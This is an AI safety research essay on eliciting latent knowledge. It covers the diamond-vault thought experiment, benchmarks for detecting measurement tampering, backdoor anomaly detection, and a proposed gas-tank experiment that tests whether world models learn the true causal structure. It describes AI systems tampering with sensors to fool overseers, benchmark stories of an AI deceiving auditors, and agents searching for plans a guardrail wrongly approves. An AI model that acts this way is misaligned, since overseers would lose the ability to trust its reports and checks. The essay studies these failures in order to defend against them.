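A world model trained on text and sensor readings learns mostly from reports, which can be false. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences by searching for actions after which its predictor predicts that the camera will show the diamond in place. Some of these actions protect the diamond and others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera, but the predicted video looks the same in both cases.

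One remedy is to train a second output, called the reporter, to indicate whether the diamond is still there. People can label the training examples correctly if the cases are simple enough, but two very different reporters fit those labels equally well. The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state and expresses it in human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

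Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, since otherwise it couldn't forecast the faked video. This should be checked, because the models in the experiments with hidden mass and drag forecast many things well without a usable representation of every variable. The reporter can therefore fail because the world model lacks the fact, or because the reporter describes only what people would think even though the world model contains the fact.

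Bengio and colleagues try to build the distinction between facts and reports into the training data by marking each record as either a direct observation or a claim by a particular source. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes this as the difference between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true". For each claim, the model must also estimate the probability that it is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why the source made it. A page on a flat-Earth website is then good evidence of what its writers claimed, but the probability that the Earth is flat stays negligible because so much other evidence contradicts it.

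Labelling a variable "X is true" doesn't guarantee that it tracks whether X is true. Suppose a model learns about the diamond only from three sensors, each independently wrong 10% of the time. Their frequent agreement suggests a common cause, which the model could label "the diamond is there". But if a thief sometimes makes all three behave just as they do when the diamond is there, the variable that best explains the readings is "the diamond is there or someone has tampered with the sensors". More readings from the same sensors would only reinforce the mistake.

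Bengio and colleagues expect wider evidence to correct such errors, because a variable with the wrong meaning would conflict with other measurements and sources. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases and contradictions. But a variable can be consistent and still have the wrong meaning, so some tests also need cases where the truth is known.

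They also acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a network may contain information that never appears in its stated explanations. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the approach is still enough for safety, because the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. This doesn't help if the world model never represented the tampering.

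### Tests in which every sensor is wrong

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into a test with known answers. Each example is a short Python program in which the vault is a list containing a Diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the list, then three measurements check for an object with a diamond's shine, an object with a diamond's hardness, and the word "Diamond" in the printed list. In a fake positive, the diamond is gone but all three checks pass. For example, a rock with the same hardness may have replaced it, while altered functions fake the other two results.

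Three other datasets have the same form. One contains stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors about a profit target, another contains instructions for rewriting texts, and the last contains programs that may pass all their tests but still be wrong.

Detection methods learn from trusted examples, whose measurements always match the truth, and from untrusted examples, an unknown minority of which are fake positives. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a method rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

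Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in the models' activations. One of their better methods trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests incomplete tampering, then applies the probe to cases where all the measurements look right. This method beat simple baselines on three datasets. On the fourth, the programs with tests, no method closed much of the gap to a classifier trained on the true labels.

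On the stories, the classifier trained on true labels was almost perfect, so the texts contained the necessary information, but the best detection method did much worse. Some probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they usually rated fake successes above real ones. The paper is inconsistent about the vault dataset. According to the results section, no method came close to the classifier trained on true labels, but a summary table lists four that did.

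The tampering in these datasets is also easier to study than real tampering would be. Roger and colleagues designed it themselves, while an AI system searching for plans might find tampering that leaves fewer traces. The method that looks for disagreement also needs examples in which tampering partly failed.

Later work has had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors of unusual internal activity in language models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how far trusted data account for a model's behaviour on a new input. This method consistently detected backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) with an AUROC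 of at least 0.98, but the paper has only preliminary results for other anomalies.

Even an AUROC of 0.98 may not be enough when tampering is rare. Suppose the scores for normal and tampered cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold allows false alarms in 1% of normal cases. The detector then catches about 72% of tampered cases. If one case in 10,000 involves tampering, only about one alarm in 140 correctly flags tampering.

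### A gap too small for the loss curve

Rare hazards are also hard to notice while a model is training. Suppose a hidden variable matters for one token in 100,000, and a model that ignores it loses 1 nat on that token, which means giving the correct token about 37% of the probability it should have. The average loss rises by

(1/100,000) × 1 nat = 0.00001 nats per token

Random differences between training runs are much larger than the effect of the hidden variable. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of five 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0082, about 800 times that effect. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found typical differences of about 0.01 between runs of a 124-million-parameter model. The problem remains in larger models. With three seeds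 per setting, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) could rule out only improvements larger than 0.0023 to 0.0046 from one method, in models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters.

Suppose you train one model that uses the hidden variable and one that ignores it, then keep whichever has the lower loss. With a standard deviation of 0.0082, you would keep the one that uses the variable about 50.03% of the time. To detect the difference reliably from average losses, you would need about five million runs of each kind.

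A network may still learn the variable, because ten billion training tokens include about 100,000 where it matters. Scoring only those tokens makes the gap 1 nat again, which a modest number of examples would reveal, but this requires knowing which tokens to score. *Where World Models Break* (2026) instead searches for ordinary inputs that cause large errors, and averages roughly the worst 40% of the errors rather than all of them. In one case, the error in an object's predicted position rose from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels, while the error in reading its position from the model's internal state rose only from 1.1 to 1.7, so an ordinary probing test would have missed most of the failure.

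Theoretical guarantees about averages have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident mistakes become vanishingly rare among the questions a predictor will face, provided that its answers to those questions converge to the posterior. They note that some such mistakes may remain after any finite amount of training. If one question in 100,000 concerns a particular hazard, a predictor could get every such question wrong and still be right 99.999% of the time.

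They therefore require safety-relevant questions to make up a minimum share of the training objective. If questions about this hazard were 1% of it, ignoring the variable would raise the loss by 0.01 nats instead of 0.00001. This is a sensible remedy for hazards the designers already know about.

### A tank with three possible structures

An experiment that could settle the convergence question needs a known structure and at least one rival that predicts equally well in training. For example, consider a simulated gas tank in which the heater affects the temperature and the temperature affects the pressure. Each is either high or low. The heater is high half the time, the temperature matches the heater with probability 0.8, and the pressure matches the temperature with probability 0.8. Two other structures produce exactly the same passive data, but all three differ when someone sets the temperature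 to low:

| Structure | Chance that heater is high | Chance that pressure is high |
|---|---|---|
| Heater → temperature → pressure | 50% | 20% |
| Pressure → temperature → heater | 20% | 50% |
| Heater ← temperature → pressure | 20% | 20% |

The simulator also has cold days, labelled in the data, on which the heater is high 90% of the time. These days give networks a chance of finding the true structure from passive data. As with the two coins in a new environment, only one rule has to change under the true structure, while two or three have to change under its rivals. The training loss still can't favour any of these structures, but a bias towards simple solutions could favour the true one.

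In half of the runs, the true chain is reversed, and the rule that determines the pressure is the one that changes on cold days. A network that always assumes the same direction would be right only half the time. This avoids the problem in Xun's first experiment, where every effect in training was positive.

Each network trains on one of two kinds of data. The passive arm uses recordings of the tank, and the interventional arm replaces 10% of those recordings with episodes in which the simulator sets either the heater or the pressure. Both arms also include commands that switch an unrelated lamp on and off, so that every network can learn what a "set" command does. Neither arm includes episodes in which the simulator sets the temperature, because that intervention is the main test.

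The tank also has a rare hazard, a relief valve that is stuck in one episode in 1,000. An early reading reveals whether it is stuck. Each episode has 100 readings, and the last one shows whether the pressure is still high after the valve should have opened. The pressure is still high in 37% of ordinary episodes and in every episode with a stuck valve. Ignoring the valve therefore adds about 1 nat of loss on one reading in 100,000, as in the calculation above.

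### Sizes, controls and thresholds

The sweep could use four model sizes, from 1 million to 1 billion parameters, and four datasets, from 10 million to 10 billion readings. A wide range helps show whether the structural error levels off or keeps falling slowly. Using three architectures and both arms gives 96 settings, or 960 runs with ten random seeds per setting.

One pass through the data in every run would take about 51 PF-days in total, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per reading. That is about 16 times the compute used for the largest puzzle-cube model. Some large networks may need more training, since they learned the puzzle cube late in training.

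Several controls show whether the test works:

- The true simulator serves as the oracle and must pass.
- Simulators of the rival structures must match its training loss but fail when the temperature is set.
- A memoriser shows how far copying can go.
- Untrained networks show what a probe can read without any learning.
- A small network trained on the true valve labels checks that the early reading really reveals a stuck valve.
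- In one version of the passive arm, cold days are the same as other days. No learner can then do better than chance across the two chain directions, so a network that did would reveal a leak in the design.

The researchers should publish the thresholds before training. A network's loss per reading must be within 0.001 nats of the true simulator's. After the researchers set the temperature, the network's probabilities for the heater and the pressure must each be within 0.05 of the true ones, while each rival structure is off by 0.30 on at least one of them. A stuck valve raises the true chance of high final pressure by 63 percentage points, and the network's forecast must rise by 0.8 to 1.2 times that amount. The valve needs this separate test because a network that ignores it can easily meet the loss threshold.

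A setting passes if at least nine of its ten seeds meet the structural thresholds. If each seed were equally likely to produce either chain direction, a setting would pass the temperature test by luck about 1% of the time. One lucky pass among the 48 passive settings would be unsurprising, so a claim about scale should require a pass at each of the two largest sizes.

As a related test of their theorem, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Researchers know the right structure in the tank, so they could count the networks with the wrong one at each level of loss.

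### What each result would support

| Result at the largest sizes | View it supports | Result that would refute that view |
|---|---|---|
| Every architecture passes in both arms, and structural errors keep falling towards zero | Scale alone suffices | Structural error in the passive arm levels off while the loss matches the true simulator's |
| Every architecture passes in the interventional arm, but none does in the passive arm | Scale suffices with interventional data | Networks correctly predict the effects of setting the heater and pressure, but still fail when the temperature is set |
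| Some architectures pass and others fail, with the same data and equal loss | The outcome depends on inductive bias | Every architecture recovers the true structure once it has enough data |
| Seeds of the same architecture split between the structures in both arms, at every size | The structure stays undetermined | Nearly all seeds settle on the true structure in either arm |

Success in the passive arm would still depend partly on inductive bias, because the rival structures fit those data perfectly. It would show that the tested architectures share a helpful bias towards simple structures, and that scale preserves or strengthens this bias. The result wouldn't apply to a world where the true structure is the more complicated one. If nearly all the networks learned the same wrong structure, that would also be evidence of inductive bias, since the data don't favour that structure.

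The large networks might pass the temperature test but fail to account for the valve. The number of episodes with a stuck valve ranges from about 100 in the smallest dataset to about 100,000 in the largest. If the forecasts depend more on the valve as this number grows, researchers can estimate how many examples a network would need to learn a similar hazard. If the forecasts still don't depend on the valve after 100,000 examples, a second sweep with a stuck valve in one episode in ten would show whether rarity is the cause.

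### From the tank to frontier models

Results from a three-variable tank might not carry over to frontier models, which have seen far more varied data. That depends on why the small networks fail. More parameters can't help if the data fit several structures equally well. But if the cause is the networks' inductive bias, a frontier model might succeed, since it may have learned from text how interventions work. Researchers would have to test the frontier model directly.

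Such tests are feasible. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven frontier models short records, such as the track record of a news source, for which the correct answers were known exactly. He asked each model directly for the probability of an event. In separate calls, he asked for the probability of each hidden cause and the probability of the event given each cause. The direct answer should equal the average of the event's probabilities given each cause, weighted by the probabilities of the causes. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer and this average differed by a mean of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Three other models had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when he reworded the questions.

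Nearly all the models gave consistent answers to questions about interventions. But these questions came with a complete table of counts for one confounder (a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome), so they tested whether a model can use a causal structure more than whether it can find one.

The study also shows that consistent answers can be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own averages by 0.08 in log-odds but from the true values by 0.34, or roughly 8 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Part of that error was unavoidable, because many questions gave only verbal descriptions such as "usually". Within every model, though, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate.

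Researchers could test a frontier model on the tank by fine-tuning it on the same recordings. They would need to replace "heater", "temperature" and "pressure" with invented names, because the model has already learned how gases behave. Repeating the test with the real names would show how much that earlier learning contributes.

### Is the full structure necessary?

A guardrail doesn't need a world model that is correct in every respect. Christiano and colleagues suggest that honest answers to narrow questions might be enough. In the tank example, a model in which temperature controls the heater has the wrong structure. But if temperature also controls pressure in that model, it correctly predicts that cooling the tank leaves only a 20% chance of high pressure. If cooling is the only action anyone will take and pressure is the only danger, the error about the heater does no harm.

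The same model fails when the question changes slightly. Turning the heater off reduces the true chance of high pressure to 32%, but the model predicts that it will stay at 50%. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves more generally that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, and that the approximation becomes exact as its decisions become optimal. A guardrail that has to judge more kinds of action needs to capture more of the true structure.

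Even a fixed set of questions can require a very accurate world model if a capable agent chooses the cases. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 unsafe plans, a rate that may look acceptable on a random sample. An agent that keeps proposing different unsafe plans would get one approved after about 1,000 attempts on average if the errors are independent, and sooner if it learned what the guardrail misses. Researchers who rely on narrow questions should therefore test the answers on plans that an agent found by searching for mistakes, as in the chess experiments that used the moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply.
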